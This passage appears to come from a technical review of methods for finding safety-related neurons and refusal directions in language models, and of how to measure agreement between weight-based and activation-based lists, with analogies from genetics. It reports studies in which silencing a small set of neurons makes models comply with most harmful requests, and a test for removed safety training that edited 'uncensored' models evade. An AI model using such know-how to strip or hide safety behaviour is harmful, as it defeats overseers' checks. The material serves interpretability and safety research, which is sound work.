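Evidence also suggests that contrasts measure more than topic. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote 32 prompts so that each kept its subject but invited a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the mean-difference direction and added it to Gemma-2-9B-IT's activations. The paper concluded that such directions mainly track the reason for a refusal, and that this reason is separable from the topic. The result applies to a direction across a whole layer, so a single neuron in that layer could still follow the topic.

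### Before and after safety training

A model contrast avoids the matching problem because both models process the same text. Chen and colleagues introduced a widely cited version in 2024, using three models. They first trained each model to follow instructions, then trained it further on human preferences for harmless answers. They mainly compare these two stages, so the "before" model is not a base model.

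The instruction-tuned model answered 200 prompts, and both models then read each prompt together with that answer. Each neuron's change score is

S = √(average of (activation before safety training − activation after it)²),

where the average covers every token of the answers, about 40,000 readings per neuron. Squaring stops opposite changes from cancelling. A neuron whose activation rises by 1 on half the tokens and falls by 1 on the rest has a mean difference of 0 but a change score of 1.

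The comparison makes sense only if a given neuron does the same job in both models. Chen and colleagues used a training method that rescales each neuron's activation and leaves the original weights unchanged to ensure this. Developers often retrain all the weights, and Chen and colleagues say they do not know how that would affect the safety neurons.

The table gives the results of their patching test in the instruction-tuned models, using the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores. A separate model scored the answers for harm, and lower scores mean safer answers. The last column is calculated from these scores.

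| Model | Share of neurons patched | Before patching | After patching | Safety-trained model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama2-7b** | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| **Mistral-7b** | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| **Gemma-7b** | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

For Gemma, the recovery of over 90% reported by Chen and colleagues holds only as a ratio of the two final scores (93%), which also counts safety the model already had before patching. Patching worked less well in the raw base models, closing 63% to 67% of the gap. The change score still finds neurons that matter, since patching random ones had no effect.

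Two further checks support the ranking. Chen and colleagues patched successive blocks of 20,000 neurons further down the list, and the effect faded quickly. They also repeated the training with five random seeds, and the lists overlapped by more than 95%.

However, the list is not specific to safety. Chen and colleagues applied the same procedure to models trained to be helpful and found about 15,000 neurons on both the safety and helpfulness lists. Copying these neurons' activations from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one made the safety-trained model more helpful and less safe. A change score, like a weight difference, reflects whatever the training altered, and here many of the neurons it identified served both purposes.

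Chen and colleagues checked which words the output weights of the top neurons promoted in Llama2-7b. They found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing about safety. A researcher reading the weights this way would have had no reason to select these neurons, so they would be activation-only components.

### Neurons that matter for every harmful query

Some methods that use activations do not compare two conditions at all. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, measure how much a layer's output changes when they silence a neuron:

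removal effect = ‖output without the neuron − normal output‖,

where the bars mean the length of the difference. A neuron makes the list only if its removal effect reaches a threshold on every harmful query. With a threshold of 1, a neuron with effects of 2, 2 and 2 on three queries stays, while one with effects of 9, 9 and 0.5 does not. Adding a query can only shorten the list, and lists made from queries in different languages typically had less than 30% of their neurons in common.

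This is not a pure contrast, because the score is the effect of a removal and the selection uses no harmless prompts. It also includes information from the weights. Removing an MLP neuron takes away its activation multiplied by its output weights, so its removal effect is

|activation| × ‖output weights‖.

Wanda's score has the same form, so this list and a Wanda list should have some overlap. The removal effect measures a causal effect, but only on one layer's output, which may or may not change whether the model refuses.

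Without harmless queries for comparison, neurons that matter for all text could also be selected. A later test suggests that this was not a major problem. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues silenced about 0.5% of the neurons in Llama2-7B-Chat, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 4% to 87%, while average accuracy on two tests of general ability fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%. Silencing the same number of random neurons raised the share of successful harmful requests to only 6% and lowered accuracy to 35.6%. The pattern was similar in two other models.

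In Llama2-7B-Chat, 77% of the listed neurons were in attention. Chen and colleagues searched only the MLPs, so their list could not have included most of these. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues could almost completely break the model's refusals by silencing only the listed neurons in its first ten layers. In versions of the same 32-layer model, however, Chen and colleagues found most of their neurons in deep layers, and Zhao, Li and colleagues found theirs concentrated in layers 12 to 16. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the three groups define neurons differently and did not all use the same version of the model. But they do mean that the result of comparing a weight list with an activation list depends on which activation method is used.

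### Google's test for altered safety training

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) applies the prompt contrast to whole models. The test, developed at Google Cloud, is meant to detect when someone has removed or weakened a model's safety training. It uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts, including harmful content. Some pairs share a topic, such as hacking into someone's bank account and setting up one's own. Others match only in wording, such as building an explosive device at home and building a birdhouse at home, so a neuron that responds to explosives would still respond differently to the two prompts.

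The test computes a mean-difference direction in each of the model's middle layers and measures how far each prompt's activations lie along it. It then calculates

separation = (harmful average − harmless average) / pooled standard deviation,

which is Cohen's d for a direction instead of a neuron. It keeps the layer with the largest separation, and a model passes if the result is above 3.5.

Messenger tested 14 models (seven instruction-tuned models, two base models and five variants built to refuse less) and also gave each one 20 harmful requests. Models with larger separation on harmful content complied less often, with a correlation of −0.546 (p = 0.043), so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. When Messenger compared only the models' ranks, the correlation weakened to −0.423 (p = 0.13), which is not statistically significant. This is modest evidence that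 the contrast is related to behaviour, because with only 14 models, a few unusual ones can change the correlation considerably.

The individual scores are also uncertain. Messenger repeatedly resampled the 16 pairs to see how much each score depended on them. The typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 wide, almost as large as the pass mark, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the pass mark. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37, which is above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Scores tend to be too high because the test measures separation on the same prompts it used to choose the direction. When Messenger left out each model in turn and classified it using pass marks set on the other 13, 10 of the 14 models were classified correctly.

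Two of the errors show the limits of a contrast. Gemma-2-9b-it had a separation of 4.66 and complied with 5% of the harmful requests. A version edited to remove its refusals had almost the same separation, 4.54, but complied with all of them. DarkIdol, an "uncensored" version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a separation of 5.45 and complied with 97%.

Messenger's second check compares a model's direction with the original model's. He reports that it detects the edited Gemma model, but the average similarity he gives, 0.83, is above the check's pass mark of 0.8. Neither check detected DarkIdol.

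The two base models had separations below 0.7, which Messenger attributes to their lack of safety training. However, Lee, Lee and colleagues found that base models separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as aligned ones. The results may differ because the studies used different prompts or measured separation differently. Until someone resolves this conflict, a low score on this test is weak evidence that a model cannot distinguish harmful from harmless prompts.

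### Activity that does not affect the output

DarkIdol's activations still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, but the model hardly ever refused. A single component's activations can also differ between the two kinds of prompt with little effect on refusal. If a neuron's output weights are close to zero, a difference of 4 in its activation adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Two neurons with large differences can also have opposite output weights, so that their contributions cancel. The mean difference doesn't reflect either effect, because it is calculated from activations alone.

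Adding or subtracting a refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues found that they could set 85% to 96% of the numbers in such directions to zero and keep most of this effect, so much of a measured activation difference may be unnecessary for changing the model's behaviour.

*SafeSeek* tries to avoid the problem by scoring components on their effect. It gives each component an on-off switch and uses gradients to find a small set that reproduces the full model's output on safety data. In one test, removing a set of about 3% of the attention heads and 0.8% of the neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. A list made this way is stronger evidence of causation than a list of activation differences. But like Wei and colleagues' weight list, it already depends on interventions, so it can't serve as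 an independent activation list.

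## Measuring how far the two lists agree

Concordance is the measured agreement between two lists, judged against the agreement that chance would produce. For one list from weight analysis and one from activation contrast, measuring it takes five steps:

1. Convert both lists to the same unit, such as neurons.
2. Fix the length of each list.
3. Calculate the overlap.
4. Compare the overlap with chance.
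5. Compare it with each method's self-agreement, meaning how far the method returns the same components when its data or settings change.

### Converting weights to neurons

Activation contrasts usually score neurons or attention heads, while magnitude, SNIP and Wanda score single weights. A single weight has no activation, so a researcher normally combines the weight scores into one score per neuron before comparing the lists. The choice of combining rule can determine whether the two lists agree.

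Comparing neurons instead of weights can raise or lower the measured agreement between two lists. Suppose neurons A and B have four weights each. If one method lists weights A1 and A2 and another lists A3 and A4, the lists share no weights. But if a neuron counts as listed whenever any of its weights is listed, both methods list only neuron A and agree perfectly. Now suppose one method lists A1, A2, A3 and B1, and the other lists A1, B1, B2 and B3. The lists share two of the six weights they name between them. If each method then selects the neuron with the most listed weights, the first selects A and the second selects B, so they share no neurons.

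The "any weight" rule fails in large models. Suppose 10,000 neurons have 1,000 weights each and a method lists the top 1% of all weights. If those weights were spread at random, the rule would leave out fewer than one neuron on average. The resulting list would include virtually every neuron on any activation list, so the overlap would not show whether the two methods agree. Counting the listed weights in each neuron also fails if the method ranks weights within each row, as Wanda normally does, because every row then has the same count.

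A researcher can instead add up the raw scores or take the largest, but these two rules can also rank neurons differently. A neuron with weight scores of 9, 0, 0 and 0 ranks above one with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 by largest score, but below it by total. If there is no good reason to prefer one rule, reporting the agreement under several is worthwhile.

Component size is a further problem, because larger components get more high scores by chance. Li, Brown and colleagues (2011) faced a similar problem in *Measuring reproducibility of high-throughput experiments*, which compared nine programs that list the places where a protein binds to DNA. The programs reported regions of very different widths, and a wide region is more likely to include a true binding site by chance. The researchers therefore trimmed the wider regions to 40 DNA letters, the width that the narrowest program used. The equivalent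 for a language model is to divide a component's total score by its number of weights, or to compare only components of one type.

Two lists of "neurons" may still use different units. In many models, each position in the middle of an MLP has two values that the model multiplies together. *NeST* scores the two values separately, so the same position can appear on its list twice, while a method that scores the product lists it once. Both methods must also have searched the same parts of the model. If the activation method covered only MLPs, a fair comparison excludes attention from the weight list and the total number of components.

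### Overlap and chance

Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons, a weight method and an activation method each list 100 of them, and 12 neurons are on both lists. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union (IoU). It divides the number of components on both lists by the number on at least one:

Jaccard = 12 / (100 + 100 − 12) = 12 / 188 = 0.064.

If the lists had nothing to do with each other, each neuron on the weight list would have a 1% chance of being on the activation list, so chance gives 1 shared neuron on average. The hypergeometric test gives the probability of sharing at least 12 by luck. It treats the activation list as 100 draws, without putting anything back, from an urn with 100 red balls (the weight list) and 9,900 white ones. The probability of drawing exactly x red balls is

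P(x) = C(100, x) × C(9,900, 100 − x) / C(10,000, 100),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up P(12), P(13) and so on to P(100) gives about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 4 billion. The two methods almost certainly have something in common.

They still disagree about 88 of the 100 neurons on each list. The test shows only whether a relationship exists, and a small overlap is enough to pass it. Four shared neurons would pass at the conventional 5% level, because random lists would share four or more only 1.8% of the time. The test also gets easier to pass as the number of components grows. With 10 million weights, two random lists of 100,000 would share 1,000 weights on average. They would share 1,100 or more less than once in 1,000 tries, although the extra 100 make up only 0.1% of each list. The test also assumes that neurons enter a list independently. Neurons that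 rise and fall together tend to enter together, which makes large overlaps more likely than calculated.

Cohen's kappa measures the size of the agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement here includes the 12 neurons that both methods list and the 9,812 that neither lists, which together make up 98.24% of the total. Two random lists of the same lengths would agree on 98.02% on average, because most neurons are on neither list. Kappa is therefore (0.9824 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.11. When both lists have the same length, the formula reduces to (shared − expected) / (length − expected), which here is 11/99.

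So the overlap is far above chance and still small. Neither Jaccard nor kappa means much without the list lengths, as two further invented cases show:

| Lengths of the two lists | Shared | Expected by chance | Jaccard | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 and 100** | 12 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.11 |
| **1,000 and 1,000** | 120 | 100 | 0.064 | 0.02 |
| **100 and 1,000** | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Two lists of 1,000 neurons that share 120 have the same Jaccard overlap as the original lists, but chance would produce most of that overlap. In the last row, every neuron on the short list is also on the long one, yet both measures are still low because the lengths differ so much. A researcher should therefore choose one length for both lists before looking at the overlap, and preferably report the result at several lengths.

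The calculation of chance also assumes that every neuron was equally likely to be on each list. Suppose both methods, for unrelated reasons, pick all their neurons from the same 1,000 in the middle layers. Random lists drawn from those 1,000 would share 10 neurons on average, and 12 or more about three times in ten. The apparently overwhelming evidence would then have come entirely from both methods picking from the same layers. A matched control tests for this by drawing thousands of pairs of random lists, with the same number of neurons from each layer as the real ones, and counting how often a pair shares 12 or more. The random lists can be matched on weight size or average activity in the same way.

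The neurons on two lists can do similar work even when the lists' Jaccard overlap is low, because the measure counts two interchangeable neurons as a complete mismatch. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) addresses this by comparing each model's top five safety features across languages by both Jaccard overlap and the similarity of the directions in which the features write to the residual stream. Low overlap with high similarity would suggest that different features do similar work. In the paper's illustrated example, which compares English and Hindi, both overlap (0.000) and similarity (0.021) were close to zero. Jaccard overlap is also very coarse with only five features per list, since one shared feature gives 0.11 and two give 0.25.

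### When the order of the components matters

Both methods usually give every neuron a score, so a researcher can compare the full rankings. Spearman correlation measures how closely the neurons' ranks on one score match their ranks on the other. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

Spearman correlation gives all ranks equal weight. Nearly all of the 10,000 neurons are irrelevant to refusal, so the correlation mostly measures how far the two lists agree about irrelevant neurons. If two rankings agree perfectly on the top 100 and are random below that, their correlation is only about 0.03. Conversely, if large weights and high activity tend to go together throughout the model, the correlation may be high even when the two top-100 lists have nothing in common.

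Calculating rank correlation on only the top of each ranking doesn't solve this. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) points out that rank correlation requires both lists to contain the same items, which shortened lists normally don't. Li, Brown and colleagues add that stricter cutoffs generally give higher correlations on the same data.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids both problems. As Corsi and Urbano (2024) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, it works down the two lists and asks at each depth d what share of the top d items is common to both. Calling that share A(d),

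RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p × A(2) + p² × A(3) + …].

The number p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top ranks. With p = 0.9, RBO is 0.89 if the 12 shared neurons in the example are the top 12 on both lists, in the same order, and below 0.001 if they are the bottom 12 on both lists. Jaccard overlap is 0.064 in both cases.

RBO's weakness is that p is a free choice. Raising it to 0.99 cuts the 0.89 to about 0.3, and someone who tries several values can pick the most convenient. Ties can also distort RBO. MAPS, for example, scores an attention head by the share of word pairs it gets right, so many heads have identical scores. If the software breaks ties by component number, tied heads come out in the same order on both lists and RBO is too high. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties at random instead changed RBO noticeably in 10% of their comparisons of search-engine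 rankings and 66% of their comparisons of simulated ones. Their corrected versions of RBO handle ties directly.

### The irreproducible discovery rate

None of these measures determines how far down a list to go. Li, Brown and colleagues designed the irreproducible discovery rate (IDR) to set that cutoff for repeated genomics experiments. They reasoned that genuine signals should rank high both times and in a consistent order, while noise should rank lower and in no consistent order. Their method fits a statistical model with a reproducible group and an irreproducible group, then estimates each item's probability of belonging to the irreproducible group. The IDR of a selection is the average of these probabilities. If the four best items have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.14, the average is 0.05, so all four can be selected at an IDR of 5%.

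The method uses only ranks, so it can compare weight scores with activation differences, which have no common scale. But its original application kept only items on both lists, which for the DNA-binding programs was between 23% and 78% of the items.

Wei and Ji (2013), in *A Survival Copula Mixture Model for Comparing Two Genomic Rank Lists*, show how this can mislead. They simulated two lists from 10,000 locations in a genome, 10% of which were genuine signals. After a standard significance cutoff, 1,872 locations were on at least one list and 1,050 were on both. IDR used only the 1,050 and indicated high reproducibility, although 44% of the reported locations were on just one list. In the example with 12 shared neurons, the same procedure would discard 176 of the 188. Wei and Ji instead keep each unmatched item and record that its missing score fell below the other list's cutoff. Researchers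 studying a language model can usually take the simpler approach of calculating both scores for every neuron, so that none are discarded.

Weight analysis and activation contrast are not repeats of one experiment. A real safety neuron with small weights would rank high on only one score, and IDR would count it as irreproducible. IDR is therefore better suited to checking a method against itself, though even then it cannot detect an error that recurs. When Li, Brown and colleagues added some reproducible noise to a simulation, IDR underestimated the number of false discoveries.

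### Self-agreement as a limit

If a method gives a different list each time it runs, another method can't be expected to match it closely. Suppose two methods are both meant to find the same 100 neurons, and fill the rest of their lists at random. On each run, the first finds each neuron with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5. Two runs of the first method would share about 64 neurons, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two runs of the second would share about 25. One run of each method would share about 40, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and 40 is the square root of 64 × 25.

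This gives a benchmark for the 12 neurons the two lists share. If the weight list shares 64 neurons with its own repeat and the activation list shares 25, two methods with the same target should share about √(64 × 25) = 40, so sharing only 12 suggests a real difference between the methods. But if the repeats share only 18 and 8, the benchmark is √(18 × 8) = 12, and the lists agree as well as their instability allows. In that case, more data would be needed before trying to explain the 88 neurons on each list that are missing from the other.

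The benchmark assumes that the two methods make independent mistakes. If they use the same prompts, both may pick up the same quirk and agree more than the benchmark predicts. Changing the prompts doesn't change the list from a strictly static weight method, so its self-agreement is informative only if the researcher varies what the list does depend on, such as the cutoff, the rule for combining weights or the random seed used in training. High self-agreement is only a minimum requirement, since a stable ranking can still be wrong about which parts cause the safety behaviour.

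### Four methods on ten datasets

Li, Su and colleagues measured the self-agreement of four published methods for locating safety behaviour. The first, from Wei and colleagues, uses SNIP and Wanda scores, and Li, Su and colleagues report results for each score separately. The second, SafeNeuron, is the removal-effect method of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. The third, NLSR, trains a small set of add-on weights to make a model extra safe, then lists the largest of those weights. The fourth, SafeLayer, looks for a run of consecutive layers.

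For every method except SafeLayer, the researchers took the dataset from the original work and sampled nine more from a public collection of harmful questions. Each dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. They divided the number of components on all ten resulting lists by the number on at least one. The table gives this ten-way IoU, followed in brackets by its value after they removed components that also scored highly on everyday instructions. The ranges for SNIP and Wanda cover different list lengths.

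| Model | SNIP | Wanda | SafeNeuron | NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | 0.29–0.42 (0.17–0.24) | 0.57–0.72 (0.27–0.35) | 0.62 (0.16) | not tested |
| **Llama-2-13B** | 0.28–0.42 (0.15–0.24) | 0.55–0.70 (0.25–0.33) | not tested | not tested |
| **Llama-3-8B** | not tested | not tested | 0.58 (0.19) | 0.39 (0.08) |
| **Mistral-7B** | 0.30–0.42 (0.20–0.26) | 0.56–0.69 (0.28–0.37) | 0.57 (0.17) | 0.01 (0.001) |
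| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 0.35–0.46 (0.21–0.26) | 0.57–0.69 (0.26–0.37) | 0.48 (0.14) | 0.45 (0.09) |

Li, Su and colleagues describe most of this overlap as low to moderate and conclude that current methods do not reliably find a region independent of the dataset. The figures need careful interpretation because an IoU over ten lists is a much stricter measure than an IoU over two. The numerator counts only components that appear on all ten lists, while the denominator counts every component that appears on any of them. If ten lists of 100 neurons share the same 80, and each adds 20 that no other list has, any two lists have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67, but all ten together have an IoU of 80/280, or 0.29.

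SNIP's IoU on Llama-2-7B is 0.29 when each list holds the top 1% of weights. For ten lists of equal length, an IoU of 0.29 means that two lists share, on average, at least about two-thirds of their components. SNIP's lists therefore agree with each other more than the figure suggests, and they vary too little to explain an overlap of only 12% with a stable activation list. IoU also depends on list length. On the same model, SNIP's IoU rose from 0.29 with the top 1% of weights to 0.42 with the top 9%, and Wanda's rose from 0.57 to 0.72.

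The fall in IoU after removing general-ability components is more worrying. When the researchers removed the top 2% of general-ability weights from SNIP's top 1% on Llama-2-7B, IoU fell from 0.29 to 0.18. SafeNeuron's IoU fell from 0.62 to 0.16 on the same model, the largest drop among the methods that started above 0.5. Suppose 60 of the 80 permanent neurons in the invented lists serve general ability. Removing them leaves 20 permanent neurons and 200 occasional ones, so the ten-way IoU drops from 0.29 to 0.09.

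Much of the stability apparently came from components that matter for almost any text. These components can also inflate the agreement between a weight list and an activation list, so it makes sense to measure that agreement with and without them.

The order in which the researchers added datasets affected how stable the lists seemed. They tracked SafeNeuron's IoU on Llama-3-8B, after removing general-ability components, as they added datasets. When they started with the original dataset and then added the nine new ones, the last addition lowered IoU by only 3.3%, which suggested that it was levelling off. When they added the original dataset last, that addition lowered IoU by 23.7%. The final IoU is the same in both orders because it covers the same ten lists. The nine new datasets came from one source and were almost identical in meaning, while the original was slightly different. Repeated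 samples from one source can therefore make a method look much more stable than it would be on new material.

Li, Su and colleagues tested the effect of content directly by building datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. The similarity of two categories in meaning correlated with the similarity of their lists at 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, but only 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron. The SNIP and Wanda results come from five categories, which make only ten pairs, and the SNIP correlations on Llama-2-7B were not statistically significant. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* found that language also matters, with safety-neuron lists overlapping more among languages with plenty of training data than among languages with little. If a weight list comes from English prompts about weapons and an activation list from prompts about fraud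 in several languages, some of their disagreement may come from the prompts rather than the methods.

SafeLayer is missing from the table because the researchers could not reproduce its results. The first of its two stages compares a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find the layers at which they begin to diverge. This stage did give much the same pattern with ten different sets of harmful prompts in all four models tested.

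The second stage is meant to find the exact boundaries by multiplying the weights in a run of layers by a constant and counting the model's refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process. The code for counting refusals was not available, so Li, Su and colleagues wrote their own, using keywords and a GPT-4 judge. On 100 questions per model, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.98, so faulty counting is unlikely to explain their results. They could not match the number of refusals originally reported for the unaltered Llama 2. They also found no consistent upper boundary across three sets of questions. In Llama 2, refusals peaked when the run of layers ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29. The activation evidence for a rough zone was therefore stable, but the scaling test did not establish where the zone ended.

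The study measures only how consistent each method is with itself, and Li, Su and colleagues note that set overlap is a narrow measure of consistency. The study mainly helps someone comparing a weight list with an activation list see how much of a disagreement could come from the weight analysis alone.

### How much different methods agree in practice

Fan and colleagues compared six ways of using activations to rank neurons by how well they track a grammatical category, such as nouns. They tested BERT and two similar models, all smaller and older than those in the safety studies, and selected 10 to 50 of the 768 neurons in each layer. In BERT, a simple mean difference shared up to 66% of its neurons with one trained classifier and 55% with another, but at most 30% with a second method that also works directly from activation values. A random list overlapped with the others by less than 3%.

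Even two activation methods can therefore disagree about most of their neurons, so a modest overlap between activations and weights is less surprising. Dissimilar methods also sometimes agree. Fan and colleagues treat agreement among methods as a sign that a neuron is informative, but they warn that a group of near-identical methods can outvote a better one. Comparing three activation contrasts with one weight score would have this problem, since the contrasts may only duplicate each other.

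Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked the weights in image classifiers by absolute size, then ranked them again by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. Their paper, *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, uses "neuron" to mean a single weight. The two top-10% lists shared at most slightly over 25% of their weights. Chance would give 10%, so kappa is at most about 0.17, not far above the 0.11 in the invented example.

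The results for lower-ranked weights are harder to judge because the study's formula and chart caption describe different quantities. For the second 10% band, chance would give 30% by the formula but 10% by the caption. Even the 25% may understate the true relationship. Removing one weight from a large network barely changes its accuracy, so the ranking by accuracy is noisy, as Chen, Yin and colleagues acknowledge. They do not estimate how closely a repeat of that ranking would match the original, so it is impossible to tell how much of the mismatch is noise.

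The largest weights clearly mattered as a group. Adding a small constant to the top 10% in ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, cut its accuracy on one dataset by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random 10%. Multiplying the weights had an even larger effect, but multiplication changes large weights more than small ones.

The researchers also removed weights and retrained the rest. The networks did not recover after losing the top 10%. In the two larger networks, most of the lasting damage came from losing a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and they recovered almost fully from losing other parts of the top 10%. A list of the top 10% would therefore consist mostly of weights the network can replace, and its overlap with another list would depend mainly on these replaceable weights. The researchers did not test refusal or language models, and removing the largest tenth of a network's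 weights may do lasting harm simply by reducing its capacity.

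## How genetics reconciles association with perturbation

Reasonable methods give geneticists different lists of genes too, and geneticists have had longer to work out why. Association studies look for genetic differences between people that go with a trait such as height or heart disease. Perturbation experiments alter a gene, usually in cells or animals, and measure what changes. Weight analysis and activation contrast both correspond to association, because neither changes the model, and only intervening on the model corresponds to perturbation.

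### From a statistical signal to a gene

A variant is a place in the DNA sequence where people differ. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests millions of variants, one at a time, for a link with a trait. Because it runs so many tests, researchers usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Even so, *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases* (Wang and Huang, 2022) cites evidence that most variants that meet this threshold have no detectable effect on the trait when researchers alter them.

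The main reason is that people inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together. Geneticists call this linkage disequilibrium. A single variant that affects height can make hundreds of its neighbours appear to affect it too, and the variant with the strongest association may not be the cause. In one of Wang and Huang's simulations, two variants each had a true effect of 10, and a third with no effect often occurred alongside one or the other. The third had the strongest association, with an apparent effect of 7.8, compared with 5.8 and 5.3 for the real causes. In another simulation, two neighbouring variants had large but opposite effects that masked each other, and neither passed the threshold. Similarly, an irrelevant neuron that is active alongside two useful ones could rank above both.

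Fine-mapping is the attempt to separate the causal variants from their neighbours. In its simplest form, it assumes that a region contains exactly one causal variant. Researchers calculate a Bayes factor for each variant, which measures how much better the data fit if that variant is the cause than if none is. Then

probability that a variant is the cause = its Bayes factor / the sum of all Bayes factors in the region.

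If three variants have Bayes factors of 150, 45 and 5, their probabilities are 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025. The 95% credible set is the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95, here the first two variants. Newer methods allow for several causes in one region. The scoring methods for language models described above have no equivalent of a credible set to show when the choice between two neurons was close.

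Colocalization tests whether two signals in the same region, such as one for heart disease and one for the activity of a nearby gene, share a causal variant. It compares five hypotheses: no signal, a signal for the disease only, a signal for gene activity only, two signals with different causal variants, and two signals with the same causal variant. *Refining the genetic architecture of myocardial infarction* (2026) requires a probability above 0.90 for a shared variant. *Integrated GWAS and eQTL Colocalization Identified Candidate Genes for Growth Traits* (2026), a study of pigs, requires only 0.75 and warns that even a high probability does not prove causality. The same question can arise when comparing two lists of safety components, because two methods that both identify layer 14 may have found different neurons in it.

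Even a well-mapped variant may not identify a gene. *Mapping the functional impact of non-coding regulatory elements in primary T cells* (Alda-Catalinas, Ibarra-Soria and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 90% of disease-associated variants lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins. Many of these variants probably affect switches that control when and where genes are active, and a switch may not control the nearest gene. A burden test avoids this problem by pooling the rare variants that break a given gene and checking whether people who carry any of them differ in the trait.

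CRISPR screens provide perturbation evidence on a similar scale. A short guide molecule leads the protein Cas9 to a chosen gene, Cas9 cuts the DNA there, and the cell's faulty repair often disables the gene. Researchers give thousands of different guides to a large pool of cells, let the cells grow, and count how many copies of each guide remain. If the guides for a gene have become rare, cells with that gene disabled grew poorly or died.

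### Two association methods can measure different things

Both GWAS and burden tests link genes to traits by association, yet they rank genes very differently. *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies* (Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for 209 traits in the UK Biobank, a health database of about 500,000 people. Most genes that passed the burden test lay in a region that GWAS also found, but only 480 of the 1,852 burden results, or 26%, fell in the top GWAS regions.

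The real agreement between the two methods is probably below 26%. For height, the burden test found 82 genes, so the researchers worked down the list of GWAS regions until they had also collected 82 genes. When a region contained several genes, they chose those with the best burden results, which made overlap more likely.

For height, the two methods also ranked some genes very differently. GWAS found 382 regions, and their ranks had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with the burden ranks. The gene *NPR2* came second in the burden test, but its region was 243rd in GWAS. The region containing *HHIP* came third in GWAS, with p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁵, but had essentially no burden signal. Both results look real, because mutations in *NPR2* cause short stature in people and mice, and *HHIP* interacts with proteins that guide limb formation.

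Spence and colleagues explain the difference by separating a gene's importance from its specificity. Importance is the square of the effect that breaking the gene has on the trait. Specificity is that importance divided by the gene's total importance for all traits that affect survival or reproduction. Take two invented genes, one active only in growing bone and one that regulates many organs:

| | Importance for height | Total importance for all traits | Specificity for height |
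|---|---|---|---|
| **Bone gene** | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| **General regulator** | 16 | 160 | 0.1 |

The general regulator matters four times as much for height, but the burden test favours the bone gene. The strength of a burden result depends on importance multiplied by how common broken copies of the gene are. Broken copies arise more often in long genes, which offer more places for a damaging mutation. Natural selection then removes them faster if the gene matters for many traits. Putting these together,

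expected signal ∝ length × importance for the trait / total importance = length × specificity.

If the two genes are equally long, the bone gene's signal is eight times as strong. If the general regulator is eight times as long, the signals are equal, even though a gene's length has nothing to do with height. In the UK Biobank data, longer genes passed the test for more traits because their effects were easier to measure precisely. The effects were generally not much larger.

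The formula depends on a model of natural selection. Spence and colleagues had no independent measure of specificity to test it with, so they used a rough substitute, how concentrated a gene's activity is in the tissue that controls the trait. For nine traits where that tissue is clear, burden signals were strongest among the genes whose activity was most concentrated there.

GWAS also favours specificity, but in variants rather than genes. A variant in a switch that operates only in bone can have a specific effect on height even if the gene it controls is active everywhere. GWAS can therefore find general regulators that the burden test cannot, which may explain regions like that of *HHIP*. Chance also affects the ranking, because common variants give stronger signals and how common a variant becomes is partly luck.

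Ranking genes by significance therefore does not rank them by importance in either method. Spence and colleagues found that adding up the signals from all the variants that act on a gene gives a better measure of its importance. If a gene has a large effect on the trait, even variants that alter it only slightly will add to the total.

Lists of safety components can differ for the same reason. Wei and colleagues selected for specificity when they subtracted general ability, and their list before the subtraction was closer to a list of important weights. Both lists can be correct. Researchers need specific components if they want to alter refusal without damaging other abilities, but they also need the important ones if they want to know everything refusal relies on.

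### Perturbation methods also disagree

Perturbation doesn't always settle disputes between association methods, because different perturbations of the same gene can give different answers. CRISPR can cut a gene's DNA to produce a knockout, which is permanent. An older method uses short hairpin RNA (shRNA), which leads the cell to destroy the messenger RNA it would use to make the gene's protein. This is called a knockdown, and it reduces the gene's output temporarily and often incompletely.

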